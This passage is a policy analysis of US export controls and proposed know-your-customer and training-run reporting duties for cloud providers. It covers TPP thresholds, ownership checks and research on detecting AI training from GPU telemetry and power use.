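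Cloud providers never had access to the register, so the exemption is a smaller loss for them than it seems. The law opened the register to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, to financial institutions carrying out their own required checks. A future KYC law could give cloud providers similar access, but because of the exemption they would find almost nothing about a company formed in Delaware. The state doesn't collect owners' names when it registers a company either.

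The United Kingdom has a free public register of people who hold more than 25 percent of a company. In Singapore, a provider can buy an extract that names a company's registered shareholders, but only the authorities can see the central record of the people who control companies. The extract for the Singapore customer would name the Cayman holding company. The Cayman Islands doesn't let the general public search its ownership register, so the provider probably couldn't trace the ownership further unless the customer supplied more documents.

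The provider could ask for the Cayman company's share register and an organization chart signed by a lawyer. It would be reasonable to ask this of a customer seeking 10,000 GPUs, since the contract could be worth tens of millions of dollars and the parties would negotiate for weeks. The same request would be absurd for a hobbyist and a considerable nuisance for a start-up renting 64 GPUs.

A provider can often verify an honest customer's headquarters more easily than its human owners. A subsidiary's audited accounts usually name its ultimate holding company. If that company is listed on a stock exchange, its annual report gives its head office address. A provider can also find a large company's offices, staff and executives without special access.

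It is much harder to find a parent that wants to stay hidden. A Chinese company could ask a businessman in Singapore to hold the customer's shares on its behalf, and the registers and accounts would show a Singaporean owner. When BIS issued the affiliates rule, it acknowledged the problem of opaque ownership structures and "limited access to accurate ownership data", in a passage that Kharon quotes. A provider may learn more by asking who pays for the machines and whose engineers log in.

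### Why the remote-access rule applies to the chip

The remote-access rule regulates the movement and use of chips rather than directly regulating the sale of cloud services. The reason dates to 2009, when BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That position is why Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy.

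BIS had already used chip licenses to influence how buyers treat remote users. A rule published in the Federal Register on January 15, 2026 set conditions for exporting certain chips to China, including that the recipient use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The requirement applied only to particular sales, so it was much narrower than a general duty for data centers.

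The remote-access rule goes further than the 2009 position but does not entirely abandon it. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to export an advanced chip if it knows the chip will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to a company that meets the headquarters test. The same applies to moving the chip between foreign countries or transferring it within one. BIS considers each application case by case.

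The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a data center in Malaysia buys 2,000 chips for European customers, loses some of those customers and rents 1,000 chips to the Singapore company instead. The original exporter may have done nothing wrong, but the data center's owner or operator needs a license for the change of use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the license requirement applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. The rule also still covers a chip after it is built into a foreign-made server.

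BIS (2026) said in a press release that the rule was meant to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

Because the rule depends on exports and transfers abroad, it appears to leave out chips that never leave the United States. BIS uses the phrase "wherever located" for the data centers but describes the new restrictions as applying to overseas ones. If an American cloud company buys chips from an American supplier and runs them in Virginia, nobody exports or reexports them, and "transfer (in-country)" in export law means a transfer within a foreign country. The Singapore company's supplier might therefore need a license for chips in Johor but not for chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would do nearly the opposite, since it would apply to US providers' foreign customers and leave out most foreign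 data centers.

The Remote Access Security Act would address the cause of this gap by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that the Commerce Department could control remote access to a chip as well as its export. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The department would still have to decide which customers to restrict and what providers must check, but it could write a rule directly for cloud services, including those running in the United States.

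### About 760 chips

BIS requires a license only when the chips a Chinese company rents exceed 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832.

A data center reaches the limit with 758 H100s, which have a combined TPP of 12,000,656. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 95 servers. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 334 are enough.

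The hobbyist with one GPU and the start-up with 64 are well below the limit. The company renting 10,000 H100s would have 158 million TPP, more than 13 times the limit. But the operator might have to add its small customers' computing power together. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. If the limit applies to the combined total for all customers that meet the headquarters test, twelve Chinese start-ups renting 64 H100s each would exceed it. A cautious operator would therefore want to know where even its fairly small customers are headquartered. Morrison Foerster says the way operators must add up computing power is worth raising in comments to BIS, which are due by January 19, 2027.

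The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with 400 H100s in Singapore and 400 in Johor, all rented to Chinese companies, would exceed the limit only if the sites were linked. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest.

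A Chinese company could avoid the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, giving it 7,000 in total without any operator exceeding the limit. It would struggle to use them for one large training run, but it could easily use them for ten smaller runs or to serve a finished model to millions of people. No operator would see the whole arrangement unless the operators shared information about their customers.

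TPP measures the chips' speed, while the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in other proposals measures the total number of operations they perform. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 757 H100s would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. The remote-access rule thus covers customers far too small to train one of the largest models in a reasonable time. It also covers customers that only run finished models, so an operator still has to find out where a customer is headquartered even if it can show that the customer isn't training anything.

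### What an operator is expected to know

The license requirement depends on "knowledge", which US export law defines broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning more.

If the Singapore company's representatives use email addresses belonging to a well-known Shenzhen company, the operator can't safely rely on the Singapore registration without asking more questions. If the customer supplies convincing but forged accounts, and nothing else looks suspicious, the operator has a much better defense. The standard therefore requires more than taking a customer's word, but it is more forgiving than sanctions law, under which OFAC can penalize an innocent mistake.

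BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and to look for owners or controllers from Macau or the D:5 countries at every level of the chain. This search is wider than the headquarters test. If the Shenzhen company really moved its head office to Singapore, the operator might no longer need a license to serve it. But BIS would still expect the operator to discover the state investor's stake, which could be a reason to look more closely at the move.

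In practice, the rule pushes an overseas operator toward several customer checks:

- **The top of the ownership chain.** The operator needs the customer's legal name, its ultimate parent and evidence of where each has its headquarters.
- **Customers behind the customer.** BIS includes indirect access, so an operator that rents 1,000 chips to a reseller has to ask whom the reseller serves.
- **The amount of computing.** The operator must add up the TPP it provides to the relevant customers, across linked sites. It can do this from its billing records and chip specifications.
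- **Changes.** A customer may rent more chips, acquire a Chinese parent or start reselling. A check at signup will miss all three.
- **Purpose, in some cases.** Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, don't need a license. An operator relying on this exemption needs some evidence that the customer's chips are running a recommender and haven't been switched to training a chatbot.

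Most of these checks go beyond what AWS's published procedures routinely require of customers renting a machine. Counting TPP is the easiest check. Tracing a reseller's customers is probably the hardest, because the operator depends on the reseller, which may not want to reveal them.

The exporter also needs answers before it ships the chips, so it has good reason to question the data center, which must then question its customers. This would explain why sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly told neoclouds not to serve Chinese companies at all. A ban is easier to explain and monitor than a limit of 12,000,000 TPP.

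For operators in Singapore, the location of their own headquarters also matters. The rule requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the necessary reports are filed. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American cloud company could therefore receive chips in Singapore without this license, but it would still need a license to rent more than the limit to the Shenzhen company's subsidiary.

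### Ninety days for existing customers

Some data centers were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions", which could prevent them from buying more American chips. That would seriously threaten a neocloud that has to replace its chips every few years.

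Ninety days is tight because the operator must obtain the license in that time, not just apply for it. It must first find out which existing customers meet the headquarters test, and it may have signed up many of them without asking about their parent companies. If it doesn't get the license, it must reduce those customers' service to below the limit or end it.

The 90-day period is also a sharp change from May 2026, when BIS issued guidance telling bona fide data-center operators acting within the export rules that they didn't have to stop their existing work. Morrison Foerster warns that the November rule makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier data-center projects that served these customers. It would be sensible for BIS to clarify this, because operators who fear punishment for old contracts may hesitate to disclose their past business when applying for a license.

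### Anthropic's voluntary ownership limit

In September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, barred any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it doesn't serve. It already refused to serve customers in China and certain other countries, but companies there could still use its models through subsidiaries elsewhere.

Anthropic's ownership rule combines the percentage test in sanctions law with the headquarters test in the chip rules. If a Shenzhen company owned 60 percent of a holding company that owned a Singapore customer, Anthropic would refuse the customer, even if it wanted to make only a few requests to Claude. If the Shenzhen company held 45 percent and still ran the business, the percentage test alone wouldn't exclude the customer, though Anthropic's wider policy against control from unsupported countries might.

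Anthropic argued that companies under the control of authoritarian governments could be forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also had a commercial interest in keeping its models away from Chinese competitors. But an Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the policy would reduce revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The policy applies to people using finished models, not to companies renting chips, and Anthropic can change it at any time. It shows that, before the remote-access rule existed, a large AI company was willing to refuse customers because of their ownership. It is weaker evidence that such a company can reliably identify these customers, since Anthropic announced the limit without explaining how it would verify ownership.

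## Recognizing and reporting large training runs

A duty to tell the government that a customer is training a large AI model has less precedent than anything else proposed for cloud providers. Banks have never had to report anything like a training run, and AWS's published procedures describe no attempt to recognize one. The remote-access rule offers little precedent either, because above 12,000,000 TPP it applies to chips rented by a Chinese company almost regardless of how the company uses them.

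The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 contains the most detailed version of the duty to report large training runs. It lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, so it is unlikely to take effect as written. But anyone drafting a replacement would still have to decide what providers must report, when they must report it, and how they are supposed to recognize a reportable run.

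### The trigger, phrase by phrase

A US provider would have to file a report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person, if the transaction "could result in" someone training a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. Most of these phrases cover more than they appear to.

The term *foreign person* has the same meaning here as in the identity checks, so a wholly American developer could train a model of any size for itself without a report. But the phrase "for or on behalf of" extends the duty to American companies that train models for foreign clients. In one of the Department of Commerce's four worked examples, a US company does this on machines in a building owned by someone else. The company, not the building's owner, has to report.

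A *transaction* is any transfer of value, including an investment. In another example, a US company buys a stake in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. If the US company has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model, it has to report the deal. Cloud companies often invest in AI developers on terms like these.

The phrase "could result in training" covers transactions where training hasn't started. Training means any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, a definition broad enough to include small adjustments to an existing model. A transaction can also become reportable later, for instance if the parties agree on a modest model and then change the training procedure, or discover that the model is more capable than they expected. A provider that asked about the customer's plans only at signup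 would miss such cases.

A model would count as a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity if it met technical conditions that the department planned to publish separately. The department's examples of such activity include finding software vulnerabilities, spreading disinformation, and "social engineering", such as tricking people into revealing passwords. Providers would not have to test a customer's unfinished model for these abilities, which they could hardly do anyway.

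The proposal's definition of "knowledge" is close to the one in export law, so a provider couldn't protect itself by refusing to look. It is much less clear how hard a provider must look. Providers' yearly certifications would describe their tools for detecting training runs, but the proposal sets no standard for those tools. The department asked for suggestions of red flags that would create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model. A presumption based on order size would have been crude, but providers would have known when to act.

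### What the provider would have to send

The provider would have to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning that the transaction was covered. Signing a contract to train a covered model would be enough to trigger this duty, so a provider that signed in January for a run starting in June would have to report in January or early February. This would give the government several months' warning if the customer was open about its plans.

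The first half of the report covers the customer. It largely repeats the information in the customer identification program, including payment details and internet addresses, and adds the ultimate beneficial owner and the place from which the training request came. The second half covers the run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the model of the main AI chip
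- the policies for storing the trained model's weights and protecting access to them
- any security breach or insider incident in the past four years that exposed model weights or source code, or did other serious damage

The provider can take the chip model from its own records and estimate the number of operations, but it would have to ask the customer for most of the other information in the report. A foreign developer may be reluctant to tell its cloud provider about a security breach three years ago, and the provider has no obvious way to check the answer. Yet whoever files the report must certify that it is "true, correct, and complete". A final rule could have solved this problem by letting the provider separate what it knew from what the customer had told it.

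The customer would also usually find out about the report because of these questions. Unlike a bank's suspicious activity report, it implies no wrongdoing, and an honest developer has little reason to object beyond the risk to its commercial secrets.

The reporting deadlines can conflict when a training run uses resold capacity. A foreign reseller has 15 days from learning of a covered transaction to report it to its US provider, but the provider must report to the department within 30 days of the transaction. If the reseller learned of the transaction on day 20 and took the full 15 days, the provider would receive the report on day 35, five days after its own deadline.

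Filing a report wouldn't stop the training, because the reporting section requires no waiting period or approval. The department could request more information about national-security risks, and the answer would be due within another 15 days. A provider would have to suspend a foreign reseller that failed to fix a breach of the reporting rules, but it wouldn't have to suspend a customer merely for training a large model.

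### A threshold left for later

The proposed rule did not specify what counts as a "large" model. The Department of Commerce planned to set the technical conditions in interpretive rules, which it could update as the technology changed. One possible condition it mentioned was the amount of computing used in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Like Egan and Heim's adjustable threshold, this arrangement would have let the government keep up with more efficient training. It also meant that companies commenting on the proposal did not know how many of their customers the duty would affect.

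The best available guide is the threshold in Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The order used the same threshold for foreign cloud customers as a stopgap until the department chose its own conditions. For those customers, the run also had to take place on a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, a figure that California's legislature later copied into SB 1047. None of these provisions is in force today.

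### Seventy million GPU-hours

The number 10²⁶ is easier to judge when converted from operations into chip time. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Training runs don't reach that rate because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent utilization, a plausible figure for a large run, each H100 performs about 396 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 253 billion GPU-seconds, or about 70 million GPU-hours.

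A company with 10,000 H100s would therefore need about 290 days. Renting them would cost about $211 million at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, though actual prices vary a good deal with the provider and contract length. Each extra dollar per GPU-hour adds $70 million.

| Rental | GPU-hours | Operations at 40 percent utilization | Share of 10²⁶ | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
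| 64 H100s for 30 days | 46,080 | 6.6 × 10²² | 0.07% | $138,000 |
| 10,000 H100s for 90 days | 21.6 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 31% | $65 million |
| 10,000 H100s for 293 days | 70.3 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 100% | $211 million |
| 100,000 H100s for 30 days | 72 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 103% | $216 million |

At this level, the duty would cover very few customers. Even at 100 percent utilization, 10²⁶ operations would take 28 million H100-hours, so a provider could immediately rule out a run of that size on its own machines by any customer renting less.

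The last row of the table shows a problem with the 15-day deadline. With 100,000 H100s, a customer could finish the run in a little over 29 days. If the customer hadn't announced its plans, and the provider took two weeks to recognize the run and another 15 days to report it, the government would learn of the run as it ended.

The 293-day run in the third row would have passed the 10²⁶ mark without meeting the stopgap definition, because its ten thousand H100s have only a tenth of the speed that the order's cluster condition requires.

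Faster chips shorten all these times. Judging by its TPP, Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so 10,000 of them would need roughly 129 days. A threshold in FLOP represents the same amount of computation whichever chip the customer rents, which is its main advantage over a threshold in GPU-hours or dollars.

The provider's estimate would still be rough. The run on 10,000 H100s would take 390 days at 30 percent utilization and 234 days at 50 percent. A customer training with 8-bit numbers could work up to twice as fast on the same chips, and the invoice wouldn't show which number format the customer used. An invoice also combines everything the customer did. Over 293 days, a developer might run hundreds of small experiments, abandon two large runs and serve a finished model to the public without using 10²⁶ operations to train any single model. Billing records are therefore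 much better for ruling customers out than for proving that a reportable run took place.

Meters on the chips themselves could give a better count. O'Gara and colleagues describe this approach, called "compute accounting", in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). The meters would record clock cycles or other signs of activity, so utilization would be measured instead of guessed, although someone would still have to work out which operations belonged to which model.

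### What shows from outside

To tell whether a customer is using rented chips for a training run, the provider has to work out what the chips are doing, which researchers call workload classification. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Egan et al., 2024) starts with the simplest method, which considers only the type and number of chips available to the customer. Frontier AI work generally needs AI chips, so the provider doesn't need to investigate customers who rent ordinary processors. But a weather model or a physics simulation may run on the same GPUs, and a customer with 10,000 of them may be using them to answer users' questions with an existing model rather than to train a new one.

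The way a provider connects the machines gives some further evidence of whether a customer is training a large model. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, exchange their results so they can all make the same adjustment to the model, and repeat the process. This requires very fast links between the machines. A company serving a finished model can often split the work among small groups of chips that exchange little data with one another, and its traffic tends to be higher when its users are awake.

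Power use follows the same cycle. During training, the chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. They repeat this cycle in sync, often about once a second. Power use is less regular during inference because requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

A provider can observe all of this without opening a customer's files. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) that cloud companies typically already collect a wide variety of high-level data on customers and workloads. They listed as an open question whether anyone could use such data to classify workloads reliably, and in particular to tell whether a training run exceeded a threshold. Three studies from 2026 partly answer the broader question of classifying workloads.

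### Three tests of telling training from inference

In a June 2026 paper, Rahman and Tajdari trained a program to distinguish AI training from other computing, using nine readings that every recent Nvidia data-center GPU already provides, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Taking each reading once a second didn't measurably slow the work. They recorded about 1,400 runs of training, inference and unrelated computing on nine GPU models. The program was 98.2 percent accurate, and on types of GPU missing from its training data, it classified at least 99.4 percent of ordinary work correctly.

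Training a model takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. During inference, the model makes one pass through its calculations. Training adds a second pass to calculate how to adjust the model, which takes about twice as much computation as the first.

Even with 98.2 percent accuracy, the program could give a provider many false alarms. Judging 30 seconds at a time, it wrongly labeled about 3 percent of non-training activity as training. A customer who ran only inference all day would generate 2,880 such periods, and perhaps 88 false alarms. A provider would have to look for a pattern lasting hours or days, which should be easy enough for a run that takes months. It could also limit the check to the few customers with enough chips for a large training run.

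Getting the readings is the harder problem for the provider. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the operating system underneath. Many IaaS customers control the operating system too, and someone renting a whole physical server may have the machine entirely to themselves. The provider would then need the customer's cooperation or a way to measure from outside.

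Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program used only the power draw to distinguish training, inference and non-AI computing, with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the moment when the chip updates the model, because it draws less power then than during the heavy calculation before and after. The method doesn't rely on the customer's software, but putting a sensor on every GPU in a large data center would be expensive, and the study covers only one chip.

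A single meter for a whole building would be much cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to find the once-a-second rhythm of training in a facility's total power use, even when the rhythm drifts. In five-minute samples, the method detected at least 96 percent of open training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The power data came from a simulated data center that devoted 90 percent of its AI power to one main job, whereas a commercial cloud may have hundreds of customers in one building. A provider could meter groups of racks instead, but the 96 percent detection rate might not apply there.

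Accuracy was lower for some workloads that the researchers disguised, so these figures are closest to what a provider could expect from customers who do not disguise their workloads.

The results undermine the claim that a provider can't tell training from inference without reading customers' data, but they are not strong enough to base a penalty on. The largest real machines in the studies had eight GPUs, and a reportable run would need thousands. Large runs may well be easier to recognize, since Rahman and Tajdari found that traffic between GPUs gave their program additional clues, but none of the studies shows this for a commercial cluster. The methods also detect only that training is happening. The provider would still have to combine that with its estimate of the run's FLOP, and neither measurement reveals what the model can do.

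Better detection would also change what providers are legally expected to do. If a provider can check for training cheaply and without intruding on the customer's data but chooses not to, it will find it harder to argue that it wasn't willfully avoiding the facts.

### Cases that size and power don't settle

Suppose a foreign developer divides a training run among three providers and uses 25 million H100-hours at each. The total is enough for about 1.07 × 10²⁶ operations, but each provider sees only a third of that and could honestly conclude that the run is too small to report. The developer may not be trying to hide the run. It could train for four months with one company, then save the model and move to another that offers a better price. Switching providers this way is much simpler than training on several clouds at once.

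The proposed rule provides no way to add the pieces together. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues treat work split across accounts, providers or clusters as an open problem. Rahman and Tajdari point out that catching it depends on each provider being able to recognize its own share as training. Even then, someone has to compare the shares. A reporting threshold of 10²⁵ operations would require all three providers to report and let the government add up their shares, but it would also produce reports on many customers who stop well short of 10²⁶. At $3 per GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $21 million, which far more companies can afford than a run of 10²⁶.

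A start-up that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 64 GPUs is training a model under the department's definition. The studies suggest that a provider could recognize this, since Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings of training consisted of several forms of fine-tuning. It is harder to tell whether the provider must report the run, because that depends on which operations count toward the threshold of 10²⁶. If only the new operations count, the start-up uses less than a thousandth of the threshold. If the operations used to pre-train the model count, as the department suggested they might, the start-up could be training a covered model as soon as it begins, because the original developer may already have used 10²⁶ operations.

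On that reading, a foreign hobbyist with one GPU might trigger a report too. The provider would rarely have to file one, since it usually wouldn't know which model the customer had loaded, but reporting would then depend on what the customer chose to disclose. SB 1047 handled this better by setting a separate, lower threshold for the computing used to modify a large model. A new rule should do something similar or explicitly exclude fine-tuning.

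Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference uncertain. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The chips run inference to produce the attempts. A developer may produce the attempts on one group of machines and adjust the model on another, so that most of the rented chips look as if they are serving customers.

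Rahman and Tajdari's data has no category for reinforcement learning, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not record it, so their accuracy figures are little guide to how well it can be detected. The facility meter might also detect it poorly, because the meter searches for a cycle of about half a second to three seconds, and a model may spend minutes on its attempts before each adjustment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that the difference between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for governance, as developers get more out of finished models by letting them compute for longer. Under the 2024 definition, the attempts probably count toward the total because they are part of how the model learns, so a provider that counted only the machines that looked like they were training could report a fraction of the true number.

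The most common difficulty will probably be that the provider doesn't know what a customer will use a reserved cluster for. If a company in Singapore reserves 10,000 H100s for a year, it has 87.6 million GPU-hours, enough for about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. It may plan to train one very large model, train 50 small ones or run a chatbot service. Taken literally, "could result in" makes the reservation reportable on the day the company signs. The department's example of the cloud credits suggests a narrower reading, in which the reservation is reportable only if the provider has some reason to believe that the customer intends to train a covered model.

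The literal reading is fairly workable. Few foreign customers reserve this much computing, so the extra reports would be a small burden, and the provider could file them without monitoring anyone. But half of the form would be empty, because it covers details of a training run that may never happen. It would be better for the provider to file a simpler notice when a customer makes a large reservation, then a full report once the customer confirms a run. The 15-day deadline would also matter less, since the government would know about the customer before it started using the chips.

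### The warning signs of May 2025

On May 13, 2025, four months after President Trump revoked Order 14110, the Commerce Department again addressed foreign AI training, this time through export controls. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains when training a model for a company headquartered in China, or another country under a US arms embargo, may require a license. The requirement depends on whether the exporter or provider knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and there is no FLOP threshold.

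The policy covers chip exports to a cloud provider that will do such training, and changes in the use of chips that a provider already has. It also covers any "support" by a US person that may assist the training. Support doesn't have to involve moving a chip, so this category could apply to an American company renting out machines in Virginia, a case the remote-access rule appears to leave out. But the provider would have to know that the customer was training a model and what the model was for. Power readings might help the provider detect training, but they can't show the model's purpose.

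A companion document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists 11 red flags for companies that sell advanced chips. Most are signs of ordinary smuggling, such as a buyer with no online presence or a delivery address at a law office. The eleventh is a customer that rents out computing power through the cloud but does not or cannot affirm that its own users aren't headquartered in China.

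BIS also recommends asking cloud providers to attest in writing that they aren't giving access to advanced chips for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. A neocloud that signs this has to know something about what its customers do, as well as where they are based. It would probably ask them to sign a similar statement, so its attestation to the chip seller would depend on theirs. BIS suggests on-site visits or independent auditors to confirm a different attestation, about whether the data center has the equipment and authorization to run the chips. An inspector can see the cooling equipment but would have more trouble confirming what a customer computed last month.

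The guidance comes closest to a size threshold when it advises looking harder at data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at most, so 10 megawatts would power roughly 8,000 of these GPUs, before allowing for cooling. At 40 percent utilization, they would need a year to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS thus recommends extra scrutiny even for sites that could train a model of that size only slowly, if at all. The measure is practical because a seller can check it against the building's power supply without estimating anyone's FLOP.

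Under the 2024 proposal, the government would have received a report on every large foreign run that a US provider knew about, including one by a harmless company in Norway. The 2025 guidance produces no regular reports. Companies gather evidence for their own protection, and the government sees it if someone applies for a license or comes under investigation. That may be enough for export control, but it doesn't give officials the overall picture of who is training large models that the 2024 reports were meant to provide.

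BIS describes training as feeding "large quantities of data" into a model and using optimization to improve its performance. This description is narrower than the 2024 definition and might leave out a small fine-tuning job. Since November 2026 the distinction has mattered less to overseas data centers above the remote-access rule's limit, but it still matters to those below it and for chips in the United States.

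### Reporting without being told to

There is no public sign that any large US cloud provider routinely reports its customers' training runs to the government. AWS's published documents don't mention such reports. A provider could be sharing information confidentially, and would have good commercial reasons not to publicize it. But Microsoft asked for a legal reporting duty in both 2023 and 2026, which suggests that it doesn't consider voluntary reports adequate.

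Voluntary disclosure to governments has come mainly from AI developers. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. A developer can explain what a model is for, how much computing went into it across several providers, and what happened in safety tests. No cloud provider could supply all of that information. But because disclosure is voluntary, a company that wants to avoid attention can decline.

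Governments can also require developers to report large training runs. Order 14110 did so, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to notify the European Commission within two weeks once they know that training has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations. This avoids most of the trouble with classification, because developers know when they are training a model. It works less well for a foreign developer with no business in the country making the rule. US law can reach the developer's American cloud provider even when it can't reach the developer, which is the best argument for putting the duty on the provider.

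A provider that voluntarily reported large training runs would risk losing customers to its competitors, as it would if it were the only one to introduce strict identity checks. It would also lack the legal protection that banks have, and might face a claim for breach of confidence. It could reduce that legal risk by providing for such reports in its contracts, at least for very large orders.

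## What industry told the Commerce Department, and how the claims hold up

The Commerce Department asked for public comment on customer checks twice. In 2021, when it had only an executive order to work from, it received 21 comments. It received 522 on its draft rule in 2024, according to *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin. The summary also predicted a final rule, which the department never issued.

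Large cloud companies and their trade associations mostly opposed the identity checks. They made six main claims:

1. Providers already do enough to keep bad customers out.
2. Identity checks don't stop determined attackers.
3. The checks would cost far more than the department thinks, and small firms would suffer most.
4. Foreign customers would move to foreign providers.
5. Providers can't know what their customers compute.
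6. Collecting the data would harm privacy and conflict with other laws.

Some of these claims have much better support than others, and a few are hard to believe together.

The filings are also less independent than their number suggests. The Computer & Communications Industry Association published a joint letter with ten other associations (CCIA, 2024), and at least four of the signatories also filed their own comments. Most of the longer filings rely on a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), which advises the president. The report concluded that identity checks on foreign customers were unlikely to reduce abuse. But the committee's members are executives from telecommunications and technology companies, so its report isn't an outside judgment on the industry's claims.

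### The case for stricter checks

The Department of Commerce wrote in its summary of the 2021 comments that commenters generally supported requiring providers to verify all prospective customers. Many wanted the rule to cover as many services as possible, and some opposed any exemptions. The summary doesn't name or count the supporters, so it's hard to tell how many of them had experience running a cloud service.

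Some of the support had little to do with foreign hackers. Many commenters wanted police to regain access to records of who had registered a website's name, which became harder to obtain after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Film studios have a use for the names of people who run piracy sites. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, the Motion Picture Association argued in a 2022 filing that web hosting and domain registration also counted as infrastructure.

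The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center, argued more generally in the 2021 round that providers may check customers less than would be best for society, even if they act sensibly in their own interest. A provider earns money from an anonymous account, but if the customer uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital bears most of the damage. The center urged the government to consider checks on business customers of internet services generally, not only on foreigners, which would also have spared providers from working out which businesses were foreign. The argument is a good reason not to let providers alone decide which checks are adequate, but it doesn't show that identity checks would reduce the damage.

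Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted the department to go ahead with the identity checks and refine them with the providers. They accepted that the checks wouldn't prevent all abuse, but thought that names, payment details and internet addresses would help identify attackers, including any who wanted to train AI models for hacking, and might deter some.

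However, they wanted the department to delay the duty to report training runs until US allies had agreed to similar rules. Allied governments might object to American officials receiving information about their companies' models, and the companies could avoid the reports by using a provider outside the United States.

Feldgoise and Dohmen also thought the department hadn't explained why it wanted to monitor training rather than the use of finished models. Criminals had already used Llama 2, which Meta had trained and released for anyone to download, so a hacker may not need to train a model. This seriously weakens the department's case for the reports, which rests on the risk of cyberattacks. It would matter less if the government's purpose were to know who is building the most capable models, and Feldgoise and Dohmen asked the department to state any such purpose openly.

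Other supporters tried to help shape the details of the rules, as the Center for AI Policy did in its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024).

BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, wanted to shrink the identity checks but wrote that know-your-customer requirements could play an important role in AI policy if they focused on the most capable models. Like Feldgoise and Dohmen, it asked the department to handle the two halves of the rule separately, but it disagreed with them about which half was more worthwhile.

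### Are today's checks good enough?

In 2021, Microsoft and Google Cloud told the department that their existing measures met the government's aims, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse*. The 2024 joint letter from CCIA and the other associations lists such measures, including requirements for opening an account, analysis of customers' behavior for signs of risk, and quick responses to incidents. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) adds procedures for handling abuse reports and "blackbox monitoring", which means observing a system without looking at what runs inside it. Neither document gives figures for how many attackers these measures catch or miss.

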